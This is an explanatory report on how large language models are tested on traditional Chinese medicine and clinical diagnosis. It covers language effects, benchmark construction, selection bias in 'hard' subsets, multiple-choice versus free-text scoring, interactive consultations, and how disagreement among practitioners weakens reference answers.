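The language of the questions can by itself have a large effect on a model's score. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, one model answered 32.2% of 115 Korean medical exam questions correctly, and 46.1% when the same questions were translated into English. Gemma may lose points on TCMQA for the same reason, but this result comes from a different model and language, so it doesn't show how many.

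Biomedical questions in the same Chinese exam can help show whether a model struggles with the language or with TCM. A model that reads Chinese badly should do badly on both the biomedical and the TCM questions, while one that lacks only TCM knowledge should do badly only on the TCM questions. Yu and colleagues' results allow this comparison between GPT-4 and Moonshot-v1, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When the prompt contained three example questions, GPT-4 was 4 points behind on biomedicine and 15 behind on clinical TCM, which suggests a lack of TCM knowledge. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was 21 points behind on biomedicine and 19 behind on clinical TCM, so the pattern disappeared. The method is sound, but 120 biomedical questions and conflicting results from two prompts are too little evidence to show whether GPT-4's problem is the language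 or TCM.

Training can close much of the gap. Cheng and colleagues trained several models on material from 18 TCM textbooks and 1,601 mock exams. An eight-billion-parameter model based on Meta's Llama rose from 28.7% to 77.4% on TCM-Eval, so a small Western model is not limited to low scores. But the training taught TCM, medical Chinese and exam habits together, so the gain does not show which of these the model had lacked.

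A model that has learned which answers exams expect can easily appear to know TCM. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the strength of their TCM model, ZhiMingTang-M1, with a question about the test most commonly used to confirm meningococcal meningitis. DeepSeek-R1 chose culture of the cerebrospinal fluid. ZhiMingTang-M1 chose a stained smear from the skin spots, which they count as correct. They attribute DeepSeek-R1's answer to a lack of TCM knowledge, but the question is biomedical, and many doctors would defend its choice.

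Contamination probably explains only a small part of the gap for some models. Qwen3-235B scored 93.5% on TCM-Eval overall and 91.0% on the 600 new questions, though Kimi-K2 fell from 93.3% to 79.7%. On TCMQA, Qwen2-7B scored 75.0% on the full set but 86.7% on the 4,801 questions that practitioners also answered, while Gemma-3-12B rose only from 39.6% to 40.9%. This difference is unexplained, but the 4,801 questions may have fewer faults, which would help a model that knows the material more than one that is mostly guessing, or a larger share of them may have been in Qwen's training data.

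A model may score poorly on a Chinese-language test of traditional Chinese medicine (TCM) because it knows little about TCM or because it handles Chinese poorly. The difference matters less to a clinic in Chengdu, which needs a model that handles both, than to an English-speaking clinic or anyone who wants to know why a model fails. To separate the two causes, testers could ask the model each question in Chinese and in an expert's English translation, and add biomedical questions from the same exam.

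### Larger models on LingLanMedBench

Huang, Lin and Lin write that no model comes close to saturating TCMQA. That is true of the 29 they tested, but they tested no frontier models. On Hua and colleagues' 1,832 licensing questions, from exams between 2000 and 2016, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 95.5% and Qwen3-235B 95.0%. Both models date from 2025 and could reason before answering. These questions differ from TCMQA's, but today's best models would probably come close to saturating TCMQA too, except perhaps on the questions with several answers.

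LingLanMedBench has 25,620 items in 13 subtasks. Besides the licensing questions, it has 5,840 on fundamental TCM knowledge and 5,948 on Chinese patent medicines, which are ready-made products based on traditional formulas. Another 4,000 items test extraction, and 2,000 patient cases appear both as open tasks and as 6,000 single-choice questions. Qwen3-32B wrote the questions on fundamental knowledge and patent medicines from structured databases, and licensed practitioners reviewed the ones that passed an automatic screen. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

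| Questions | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing exam | 95.5 | 91.2 | 87.6 | 58.1 |
| Fundamentals, one answer | 86.1 | 86.1 | 85.4 | 70.4 |
| Fundamentals, several answers | 62.4 | 56.3 | 53.9 | 35.3 |
| Patent medicines, one answer | 73.3 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 44.5 |
| Patent medicines, several answers | 42.2 | 35.5 | 35.4 | 24.7 |

Models score lower on questions from outside the exam, and the drop is largest on questions with several correct answers. The scoring rule explains part of that drop. On the fundamentals questions with several answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 had an F1 of 90.6%, so it usually found most of the right options but often missed one or added a wrong one.

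The table also offers evidence on whether Chinese models' exam scores reflect knowledge of TCM or familiarity with the exam. GPT-5 was 8 points behind DeepSeek-V3.1 on the licensing exam, but less than 1 point behind on single-answer fundamentals and 6 behind on single-answer patent medicines. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored higher on those fundamentals than on the exam, while the other three models scored lower. This suggests that familiarity with the exam accounts for part of the Chinese models' lead on it. The evidence is limited because the fundamentals questions cover different material, such as the chemical ingredients of herbs, and because Qwen3-32B, which generated them, tied for the highest score on the single-answer ones.

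### How selection lowers scores on the "hard" subsets

Hua and colleagues also report scores on a "hard" subset of 400 items from each subtask. The best overall score falls from 51.1 on the full benchmark to 31.9 on the hard subsets. This score is an average of 42 measures, including the much lower results on patient cases. Hua and colleagues treat the fall as a sign that models lack robustness. However, they chose the hard items using the scores of the same 14 models they tested, which by itself lowers those models' scores.

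They ranked each item by

D = (1 − μ) + 0.5σ

where μ is the average score of the 14 models on the item and σ is the variance of those scores. For a question marked right or wrong, the ranking depends only on how many models missed it.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose that 1,000 questions are all equally difficult, and that each of three models has an 80% chance of answering any of them correctly, independently of the others. On average, the results would be:

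| Models that answered correctly | Questions |
|---|---|
| All three | 512 |
| Two | 384 |
| One | 96 |
| None | 8 |

If the 104 questions in the last two rows are called "hard", the three models' average score on them is 31% (96 correct answers out of a possible 312), compared with 80% on the full set. But all the questions are equally hard, and a fourth model with the same ability would still score about 80% on the "hard" ones.

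Part of the fall on LingLanMedBench reflects real differences in difficulty between questions. Models that took no part in the selection give an idea of how much. BianCang-14B, a model trained for TCM, scored 91.2% on the full licensing set, as did Qwen3-32B, one of the 14 models used to select the hard questions. On the hard licensing questions, BianCang-14B scored 73.5% and Qwen3-32B scored 62.3%. BianCang-7B fell from 88.9% to 70.0%, while Qwen3-14B, also one of the 14, fell from 87.6% to 50.0%. If the BianCang models are otherwise comparable, selection accounts for between a third and a half of the fall for these two Qwen models. They may not be comparable, since their TCM training could have prepared them for some of the harder questions.

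The way hard questions are selected can even reverse the ranking of models. On single-answer questions about patent medicines, GPT-5 scored 67.3% and the much older Baichuan2-13B-Chat scored 41.6%. On the hard subset, GPT-5 scored 18.0% and Baichuan2-13B-Chat, which was not used to choose the subset, scored 24.8%. This does not show that the older model is better at difficult questions. It would be fairer to choose the hard questions using one group of models and test a different group on them, or to choose them using exam candidates' results.

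### Ayurveda, Kampo and Korean medicine

The largest test of another tradition covers Ayurveda, which originated in India. *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) collects questions from Indian government and professional exams in four fields. The Ayurveda part has 14,963 questions, 9,348 in English and 5,615 in Hindi. GPT-4o scored 59.7% on it, compared with 76.5% on Indian law. The gap may reflect the difficulty of the exams as well as the model's knowledge. Panchakarma, a group of cleansing treatments, was among the weak subjects. Models also did better in English than in Hindi, but the two sets of questions are not matched translations, so the difference may not be due to language alone.

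*AyurParam* (2025) introduces a 2.9-billion-parameter model trained for Ayurveda. The model answered 40.1% of the collection's multiple-choice questions correctly. This was the highest score in the paper's comparison, which included some much larger models, but it is well below GPT-4o's score on the whole collection.

Tests of the other East Asian traditions are smaller or newer. For Kampo, the traditional medicine of Japan, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) cites a physician-reviewed benchmark that covers examinations and consultations. *GPT-4 can pass the Korean National Licensing Examination for Korean Medicine Doctors* (Jang, Yun and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 340 questions from the 2022 exam, and it passed. A TCM test would cover only part of that exam. A preprint of the same study lists 48 questions on acupuncture, which is also part of TCM, and 32 on a subject that combines the *Treatise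 on Cold Damage*, a Chinese classic, with Sasang medicine, a Korean system that sorts people into four constitutional types and treats each type differently.

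## Testing diagnosis from patient cases

A test built from full patient cases can keep more of the difficulty of diagnosis than an exam question. How much it keeps depends on where the cases come from, how much of each case the model sees at once, what form the answer takes, and whether anything besides the final diagnosis is scored. These choices can change a model's score on the same patients by more than 50 points.

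### Choosing the cases and the task

Invented cases, called vignettes, give the tester the most control. The diabetes clinic could write one about a woman on gliclazide who often skips lunch, then add kidney disease and see whether the model's advice changes. A new vignette raises no privacy problem and cannot have been in any model's training data. But the writer already knows the answer and tends to include only the facts that lead to it.

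Published case reports describe real patients, and the diagnosis often rests on a biopsy or another definitive test. But journals print cases that are instructive or strange, so a model's score on them is weak evidence of how well it diagnoses ordinary patients. The reports may also be in the model's training data.

Real patient records come closest to clinical work because they include irrelevant findings, gaps and common diseases. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a test on 2,400 real cases in which the amount and order of the information affected models' performance, an effect that tests using tidy vignettes could easily miss. But hospitals have to remove identifying details from records and often still cannot share them, and the recorded diagnosis may be wrong.

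Giving the model the whole case at once takes little effort and leaves only one reply to score. Revealing the case in stages shows whether the model starts with sensible possibilities and revises them. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* requires three possible diagnoses from the history and a final one after the test reports. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a model reads a psychiatric case section by section and can diagnose, request more information or decline. Psychiatrists have marked the earliest section at which there is enough information to diagnose, so a tester can tell a lucky early guess from a timely diagnosis.

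The final diagnosis is the easiest thing to score, but a model can get it right without asking about something dangerous. *KlinikeBench* (2026) also checks whether the model asked the essential questions, used the required tools and stayed within limits on its actions. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, 2026) calls for similarly broad tests that cover reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources. Each addition needs its own reference answers, which are often easier to dispute than a diagnosis. For example, *DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's steps with the documented course of published cases, but a good doctor might have taken a different course. The diabetes clinic should score the decisions it will rely on, giving more weight to whether the chatbot sends someone with severe low blood sugar to hospital than to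 whether it uses the word "hypoglycaemia".

### The same 2,000 cases with and without options

LingLanMedBench shows how much the answer format matters. Hua and colleagues started with more than 13,000 case records by over 300 well-known TCM physicians and selected 2,000 with complete notes from the four examinations and at least five herbs in the prescription. In the open version, the model writes the syndrome, treatment principle, herbs and doses. In the multiple-choice version, it picks the syndrome, treatment principle and prescription, each from five options, with the wrong options taken from similar cases. The table gives the best result among the 14 models.

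| Decision | Free text (F1, %) | Five options (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Syndrome | 22.9 | 86.9 |
| Treatment principle | 22.5 | 80.4 |
| Prescription | 32.7 | 90.6 |

The two figures in each row come from different models, but GPT-5 alone shows the same contrast. It scored 32.0% on free-text prescriptions and 90.6% when given answer options.

The 90% score for recognising a prescription and the score of one third for writing one measure different things. The first is accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. The second is F1, which here is the average overlap between the model's list of herbs and the physician's. If both lists have ten herbs and share three, the F1 is 30%. The same model could still pick out the physician's prescription from five options, because it only has to rank the other four as worse fits for the patient. Neither score is the share of the model's own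 prescriptions that would suit the patient.

Options also allow guessing, though guessing explains little of the gap. Suppose a model knows the answer in a share *k* of cases and guesses among the five options in the rest:

k + (1 − k)/5 = 0.906

This gives a *k* of 88%, so guessing would add only two or three points. The options probably help much more by narrowing the search from the 7,595 syndromes in the full collection of records to five.

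Free-text answers can lose credit because of their wording. The 22.9% for syndromes comes from a lenient rule that accepts two labels as a match if their characters overlap enough (a character-level F1 of at least 0.7). Under a stricter rule, which requires one label to contain the other, the best score is 11.9%. Even the lenient rule compares characters rather than meanings, so it matches "deficiency of both qi and yin" (气阴两虚) with "deficiency of both qi and blood" (气血两虚), which are different syndromes but share three of four characters. It also misses labels that have the same meaning but few characters in common.

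A model also gets no credit for choosing a defensible syndrome other than the recorded one, and will probably lose credit on the herbs as well. TCM practitioners often disagree about a patient's syndrome, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that one set of signs can support several syndromes or treatments. The free-text score is therefore likely to understate a model's ability, while the score with options is likely to overstate it.

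The format also affects which model ranks highest. GPT-5 ranked first of the 14 at choosing the syndrome from options but eleventh at writing it in free text, behind Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model. Its free-text answers had a precision of 12.1% and a recall of 20.1%, so it seems to have listed more syndromes than the physicians recorded.

The average dose error was about four grams per matched herb. But the scoring rule records an error of zero when no herb matches, so a completely different prescription improves a model's average.

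### TCM-SD, TCMEval-SDT and TCM-BEST4SDT

TCM-SD, published in 2022, has 54,152 real clinical records, and a model must assign each to one of 148 syndromes. The fixed list makes scoring simple and avoids most disputes over wording, but a patient can have more than one syndrome at a time.

TCMEval-SDT is much smaller, with 300 cases from the internet, classical texts and hospital records. Experts annotated the reasoning as well as the result, and a model selects one or more options for the pathogenesis (how the illness arose) and for the syndrome. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran recent models on 200 of the cases, up to three times each. Repeated runs of the same model differed by as much as 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some models kept reasoning and never gave an answer. Two years of newer and larger models had changed scores by only −0.03 to +0.08.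 A single run on this test is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

*A benchmark dataset for evaluating Syndrome Differentiation and Treatment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes TCM-BEST4SDT, which tests models on treatment as well as on identifying the syndrome. The benchmark combines 300 cases, each scored on 14 points, with 300 questions on basic knowledge, ethics and safe behaviour. For each case, the model chooses the syndrome, treatment principle and location of the disease from ten options each, and the nature of the disease from four. It writes the rest in free text, including the herbs and doses, dangerous combinations, risks in pregnancy and how to prepare the medicine.

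A second language model, trained on physicians' judgements, rates whether the prescription suits the syndrome. This is fairer to valid alternative prescriptions than counting shared herbs, and it may help explain why the leading models score about 84% on these cases. However, the same model also supplies the reference answers on safety. Experts who checked its analyses of 50 prescriptions judged 90% correct, and a 10% error rate is high for questions about which herbs could harm a fetus.

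Li and colleagues included only patients who improved. That rules out treatments that plainly failed, but many illnesses improve on their own, and another prescription might have worked as well. As in *Medmarks*, the models' ranking depended on the task. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.7% on the 100 questions on basic TCM knowledge and GPT-5.2 only 65.7%, but on the cases GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher, 84.2% to 83.4%.

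### TCM-DiagCommit

In *TCM-DiagCommit*, Hou and Hu (2026) used records from TCM-SD to test three more things: whether a model can tell similar syndromes apart, uses new evidence, and waits when it should. They selected 1,834 cases covering all 148 syndromes, with at most ten per syndrome in each half of the data. They then tested five models on the 915 cases in one half.

To find similar distractors, Hou and Hu built a profile of each syndrome from short sequences of characters in TCM-SD's training records. The syndromes with the closest profiles became the wrong options. Each model saw the same patients with four sets of options, which always included the recorded syndrome:

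| Options | Expected from guessing | Accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| 10, distractors chosen at random | 10% | 63.2–66.4% |
| 10, similar distractors | 10% | 32.1–36.3% |
| 20, similar distractors | 5% | 24.7–30.3% |
| All 148 syndromes | 0.7% | 14.8–22.3% |

Every model scored 30 to 33 points lower when the questions still had ten options but used similar distractors instead of random ones. A score on a multiple-choice case test therefore means little unless the tester explains how the wrong options were chosen.

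For comparison, ZY-BERT, a small language model that Hou and Hu trained on TCM-SD's labels, scored 61.3% with 20 similar options. The records evidently contain more information about the labels than the five general models used. Part of ZY-BERT's advantage may come from learning how the physicians who wrote these records name syndromes rather than from better diagnosis.

The models receive the evidence in up to three stages: the main complaint, the history, and the examination findings, including tongue and pulse if recorded. With 20 similar options, the five models' average accuracy rose from 19.2% at the first stage to 27.3% at the third. ZY-BERT's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 61.3% on the same evidence, and most of that gain came when the history was added.

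In the last part of the test, a model can commit to a syndrome, ask for the next stage, defer the decision or abstain. The model loses 0.25 points for each extra stage, 5 for a wrong diagnosis, 1 for deferring and 1.5 for abstaining. It loses no points for a correct diagnosis. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, committing loses 5(1 − *p*) points on average, so deferring loses fewer points whenever *p* is below 80%.

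With 20 similar options, the five models committed to a diagnosis instead of deferring in 84.0–97.3% of cases, and 74.0–77.6% of those diagnoses did not match the record. Their average penalty was between 3.61 and 4.06 points per case. By this rule, all five did worse than a program that immediately deferred every case, which would have averaged 1 point. Testers should never report the penalty without the accuracy, because a program that never diagnoses anyone can have a low penalty.

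Hou and Hu's prompt warned that confident wrong answers counted as errors, but their list of its contents does not include the penalties, so the models could not have worked out the 80% threshold. The models showed some caution when evidence was scarce. In a separate set of tasks that withheld later evidence, they committed to a diagnosis in 1.2–13.7% of cases when given only the main complaint, and in 45.4–81.2% when also given the history but no examination findings. Another practitioner might also accept some of the diagnoses scored as wrong.

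### Scoring each question or the whole case

When a case has several questions, a tester can count correct answers or completely correct cases. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* (Cha, Zhao and Zong, 2026) uses both measures on 189 cases, with 473 questions in all, from the Chinese national medical licensing exam. Each case has two to four questions, which typically move from diagnosis to treatment. The last column shows the expected share of completely correct cases if errors were independent.

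| Model | Questions correct | Cases fully correct | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher, but the relation between the columns follows from arithmetic. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *n* questions in a case right with probability *pⁿ*. At 90% per question, it would get every question right in 59% of five-question cases (0.9⁵ = 0.59).

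Testers have to measure the share of fully correct cases directly, because errors within a case may not be independent and accuracy per question is therefore not enough to calculate it. In 100 cases with five questions each, 90% accuracy means 50 wrong answers. If each wrong answer falls in a different case, half of the cases are fully correct, but if all 50 fall in the same ten cases, 90% are.

Cha and colleagues' results are close to what we would expect if the answers were independent, so the fall from the first column to the second is not evidence that models lose track of a patient. The study could not have detected that, because each question went to the model in a separate conversation and a wrong diagnosis in the first answer could not affect the second. In a clinic, a wrong diagnosis would affect later decisions, so a test of connected decisions should keep the model's earlier answers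 in the conversation.

The score to report depends on how the model will be used. Accuracy per question is reasonable for a student checking facts, but the case score is more relevant for a system that will diagnose and treat patients.

### Making the model ask for the facts

The most demanding case tests give the model very little information at the start. In *Hx2Dx*, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 case reports published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 1992 and 2026 into simulated consultations. The model first receives one sentence with the patient's age, sex and reason for the visit. It then has up to 50 turns to question the patient or request examinations and tests, and can give its diagnosis at any point.

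Another language model plays the patient, using a script that contains only what the patient could know. It answers briefly and gives only the information asked for. Test results, including images, come from the original report, and any test the real doctors did not run is reported as "unavailable". For comparison, each model also diagnosed the same cases when given the whole script and all the results at once.

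| Model | Whole case at once | Had to ask |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% |

Every model lost between 25 and 37 points, and GPT-6 Luna fell from first place to third. These figures count partly correct diagnoses, such as those that name the right type of disease but not the exact one. If only fully correct diagnoses count, GLM 5.3 Flash's score drops from 54.4% to 36.6%.

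To find out why the models did worse, Ravenda and colleagues gave each of them GLM 5.3 Flash's consultations with the final diagnosis removed. Ministral 8B's score rose from 21.9% to 45.9%, and GPT-6 Luna's from 47.4% to 56.3%. Much of the weaker models' shortfall therefore came from the questions they had asked. Asking more questions was not enough, since GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of their 50 turns but scored 22 points apart.

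The loss would probably be smaller with real patients, who often mention important things unprompted. The whole-case version also includes results that may reveal the diagnosis, and the simulation gives no result for a sensible test that the original doctors did not order. A score of 54% is not necessarily poor by human standards. Three physicians averaged 54%, with a very wide spread, in *AgentClinic*, an earlier test with different cases and a limit of 20 exchanges.

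*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) found a similar gap with a different design. GPT-5.5 requested facts one at a time on 181 cases and diagnosed 52.5% of them correctly after 12 requests. When it first read the completed case and picked the 12 most useful facts, it diagnosed 77.3% correctly from those facts alone. Doctors can't choose tests after seeing the results, so the second figure is an upper limit rather than a fair target.

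Ling's breakdown of the requests is more useful for improving a model. Only 58.7% of requests brought a new fact, while 25.3% repeated information the model already had and 16.0% matched nothing in the case. Giving the model a menu of possible requests did not improve accuracy, which was 31.7% after three requests with or without the menu. This suggests that phrasing requests was not the model's only difficulty.

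The diabetes clinic can build a small test of this kind without simulating a whole consultation. It could write cases in which the patient mentions kidney disease only if asked, and count how often the chatbot asks about it before giving advice about metformin.

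## Setting the reference answer when practitioners disagree

A case test scores a model against a practitioner's recorded diagnosis, so the test is only as reliable as the practitioner. Before relying on these diagnoses, a test builder should have at least two practitioners diagnose the same patients independently and measure how often they agree.

### Calculating kappa

Two practitioners will agree on some patients by chance, especially if there are few diagnoses to choose from. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

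κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of patients on whom the practitioners agree, and pₑ is the share on whom they would agree by chance if each gave diagnoses at their usual rates without looking at the patient. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

Grant, Schnyer and colleagues (2013), in *Interrater Reliability of Chinese Medicine Diagnosis in People with Prediabetes*, had two TCM practitioners examine the same 27 people, whose blood sugar was raised but below the level for diabetes. Their main diagnoses were:

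| Practitioner 2 (rows), practitioner 1 (columns) | Kidney yin deficiency | Qi and yin deficiency | Spleen qi deficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney yin deficiency | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Qi and yin deficiency | 0 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Spleen qi deficiency | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 6 | 10 | 11 | 27 |

They agreed on the 19 patients along the diagonal, so pₒ is 70.4%. For chance agreement, multiply the two practitioners' totals for each diagnosis, add the products and divide by 27²:

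pₑ = (6 × 10 + 10 × 9 + 11 × 8) / 729 = 32.6%

κ = (0.704 − 0.326) / (1 − 0.326) = 0.56

The practitioners' agreement was 56% of the way from chance to complete agreement. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 25% to 81%, because there were so few patients. Grant and colleagues at one point describe the result as agreement on nearly 6 out of 10 diagnoses, but the 56% is not the share of patients on whom the practitioners agreed.

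Conditions favoured agreement, since both practitioners had trained at the same university, read the same patient questionnaire and followed the same structured interview, usually within an hour of each other. But their diagnoses matched for only 41% of patients when secondary diagnoses were also counted. Their notes show that patients told one of them things they did not tell the other, that the two read tongues and pulses differently, and that they gave symptoms different weight. A written case gives every reader the same history and tongue findings, but people can still weigh them differently.

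Researchers often call a kappa up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair and up to 0.60 moderate. These labels are conventions, and kappa can be low for a rare finding even when raters usually agree. In *Interobserver Reliability of Tongue Diagnosis Using Traditional Korean Medicine for Stroke Patients*, raters agreed on 92% of patients about whether the tongue was bluish purple and on 71% about whether it was pale, yet kappa was 0.42 for both. These figures imply chance agreement of about 86% for the bluish-purple tongue and 51% for the pale one. Testers should report both the percentage agreement and kappa.

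### How often traditional practitioners agree

The prediabetes result is near the top of the published range. *Experimental Studies of Inter-Rater Agreement in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Jacobson, Conboy and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 21 English-language studies in which practitioners or students examined people in person. Pairs of raters agreed 57% of the time on average (range 19% to 96%) in the nine studies that reported this figure. The average kappa was 0.34 (range 0.07 to 0.59) in the seven studies that reported one. Most of the studies had serious flaws in method or reporting, so the averages are rough.

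Agreement tends to fall as the number of possible diagnoses rises. Oliveira and Ferreira (2015), in *Effects of Diagnostic Errors in Pattern Differentiation and Acupuncture Prescription*, gave six acupuncturists in Rio de Janeiro written descriptions of simulated patients and a list of 73 syndromes. A computer had generated each patient from a textbook's list of signs for one syndrome, so each had a known correct answer. On 30 patients that a diagnostic program had diagnosed correctly, the average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.167, and individual raters found the right syndrome in 4 to 12 of the 30. Scoring only the affected organ raised kappa to 0.216. TCM physicians in a Chinese hospital might well do better, because all six raters were physiotherapists with about two years of postgraduate acupuncture training, and random combinations of signs may not resemble real patients.

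Doctors in Japan also agreed less often when a scale had more categories. In *Inter-Rater Reliability of Kampo Diagnosis for Chronic Diseases*, three doctors agreed 86% of the time on a scale with three categories, 65% on one with four and 36% on one with seven. The 86% includes partial credit for near misses, but agreement corrected for chance also fell, from 0.71 to 0.54 to 0.25.

In *Interrater Reliability of Diagnostic Methods in Traditional Indian Ayurvedic Medicine* (2013), Kurande, Bilgrau and colleagues had 15 doctors examine 20 healthy students aged 18 to 20. They calculated a weighted kappa, which counts similar diagnoses as partial agreement, for each of the 105 pairs of doctors. It averaged 0.07 for the pulse, 0.17 for the coating of the tongue and 0.28 for body constitution. The students probably differed less from one another than patients do, which would make them harder to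 tell apart.

Practitioners can agree more closely on a simple visual judgement than on a syndrome. In *Analysis of Agreement on Traditional Chinese Medical Diagnostics for Many Practitioners*, Lo, Cheng and colleagues (2011) asked ten TCM physicians to sort 15 photographs of tongues into thin, normal and enlarged. They report a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa for many raters, of 0.73. The ratings printed in their paper give about 0.53 if all disagreements count equally and about 0.70 if disagreements between neighbouring categories count less. Both values are well above the usual figures for syndromes. A test builder can therefore expect more reliable reference answers for single signs than for the diagnosis drawn from them.

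### Disagreement among biomedical doctors

Biomedical doctors disagree too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75% of the time overall and 48% for atypia, a borderline finding. It also cites trials of the American psychiatric manual in which kappa for major depression was 0.28.

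Their own analysis concerns HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that grades free-text answers against written criteria. It includes 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion, and they agreed in 77.5% of them. Two physicians would agree in about 65% of cases by chance, because physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time. Kappa is therefore a little under 0.4, close to the average in the TCM review, although a yes-or-no judgement of an answer is a different task from choosing a syndrome.

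Borgohain and Mariathas also found that differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, so replacing a few harsh graders would change little. Missing information mattered more, with physicians disagreeing in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The rate was only 13.4% where medicine itself had no clear answer. Test builders can therefore prevent some disputes by adding missing details, such as kidney function in a question about metformin. Most disputes would probably remain, since these types of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

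### What an unreliable reference does to a score

As with faulty exam answers, the effect on a score depends on how often the model makes the same mistake as the reference answer. Suppose each case has *k* options and one right answer, and that the reference answer is right with probability *r* and the model with probability *a*. If their errors are independent and fall evenly over the wrong options, the model matches a wrong reference answer with probability (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1). So:

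observed accuracy = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)/(*k* − 1)

With five options, the formula gives these scores:

| Model's true accuracy | Score if 90% of references are right | Score if 70% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| 90% | 81.3% | 63.8% |
| 80% | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| 60% | 55.0% | 45.0% |

Wrong reference answers lower models' scores and narrow the gaps between them. When 70% of the reference answers are right, a true gap of 20 points appears as 12.5 points and takes more cases to detect.

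The rate at which two practitioners agree differs from *r*, because they disagree whenever only one of them is wrong. If each is right with probability *r* and the assumptions above hold, they agree with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)²/(*k* − 1). With five options, 70% agreement implies that each is right about 83% of the time, and the review's average of 57% implies about 74%. An *r* of 0.7 is therefore plausible for a syndrome recorded by one practitioner, provided there is a right answer.

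The assumption of independent errors is the one most likely to fail. Suppose that the model and the practitioner who set the answers are each right on 70% of cases:

| How their errors fall | Model's score |
|---|---|
| Never on the same case | 40% |
| Independently | 51% |
| On the same cases, with wrong options chosen independently | 78% |
| On the same cases, with the same wrong options | 100% |

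The model has the same ability in all four rows. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a 2021 paper by Chen, Mermel and Liu that gives the same range, 40% to 100%, for references that are 70% reproducible.

Models and practitioners seem to make errors on many of the same cases. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports that dermatologists were less accurate on skin images that AI models had misclassified, and agreed less with one another about them. A model's high score against a single practitioner's answers may therefore partly reflect errors they share.

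Unreliable references can also hide a model's weakness. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority label from five other radiologists as the reference. One task was to say whether the image showed a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. Where all five labels agreed, the three radiologists matched the reference 98% of the time and Gemini 3 only 72%. Where the labels split three to two, the figures were 67% and 62%. Testing only on the disputed images would have made the model look nearly as good as a radiologist.

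### Combining several practitioners' judgements

One reviewer is too few to check a test's reference answers, even if that reviewer accepts every answer, because a second may disagree. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists labelled 50 cases from a test on choosing cancer treatment. One matched the test's label on all 50 cases and the other on 34. Fifteen of the 16 disagreements were about whether the case contained enough information or whether a treatment was the best available.

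The simplest remedy is to have several practitioners answer independently and use the majority answer. If three practitioners are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over four wrong options, the majority is right in 78% of cases and wrong in 6%, and there is no majority in 15%. Practitioners who share a teacher will share some errors, so the real gain is usually smaller. Voting can still help when pairs of raters agree poorly. In Kurande and colleagues' study, the constitution that most doctors chose agreed moderately with the results of a questionnaire and a computer program.

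Expectation-maximisation, a more elaborate method, estimates how reliable each rater is and gives the better ones more weight. In *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024), it produced the same or nearly the same labels as a majority vote on 200 of 204 skin images, even though one of the four dermatologists often differed from the rest. For a small medical test, adding another rater is probably a better use of effort than using this method.

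Discussion can correct oversights that a vote would preserve, such as a missed laboratory result, but specialists can still agree on a wrong diagnosis. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) had pairs of specialists review 300 real cases from a South African hospital separately and then agree on a diagnosis. More senior panels later re-examined 20 cases in which the specialists and the models disagreed most. Bassett and colleagues report that these reviews favoured the models' diagnoses over the pairs'. The senior panels could see both sets of diagnoses, and because the 20 cases were chosen for extreme disagreement, they cannot be used to estimate how often the other reference diagnoses were wrong.

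Consensus also makes a disputed case look settled. When an adjudicator, a third expert, breaks a tie, Elangovan and colleagues advise treating the decision as one more opinion, because another adjudicator might decide differently. Practitioners should therefore record their own answers before they meet, and the test builder should publish those answers with the agreed one.

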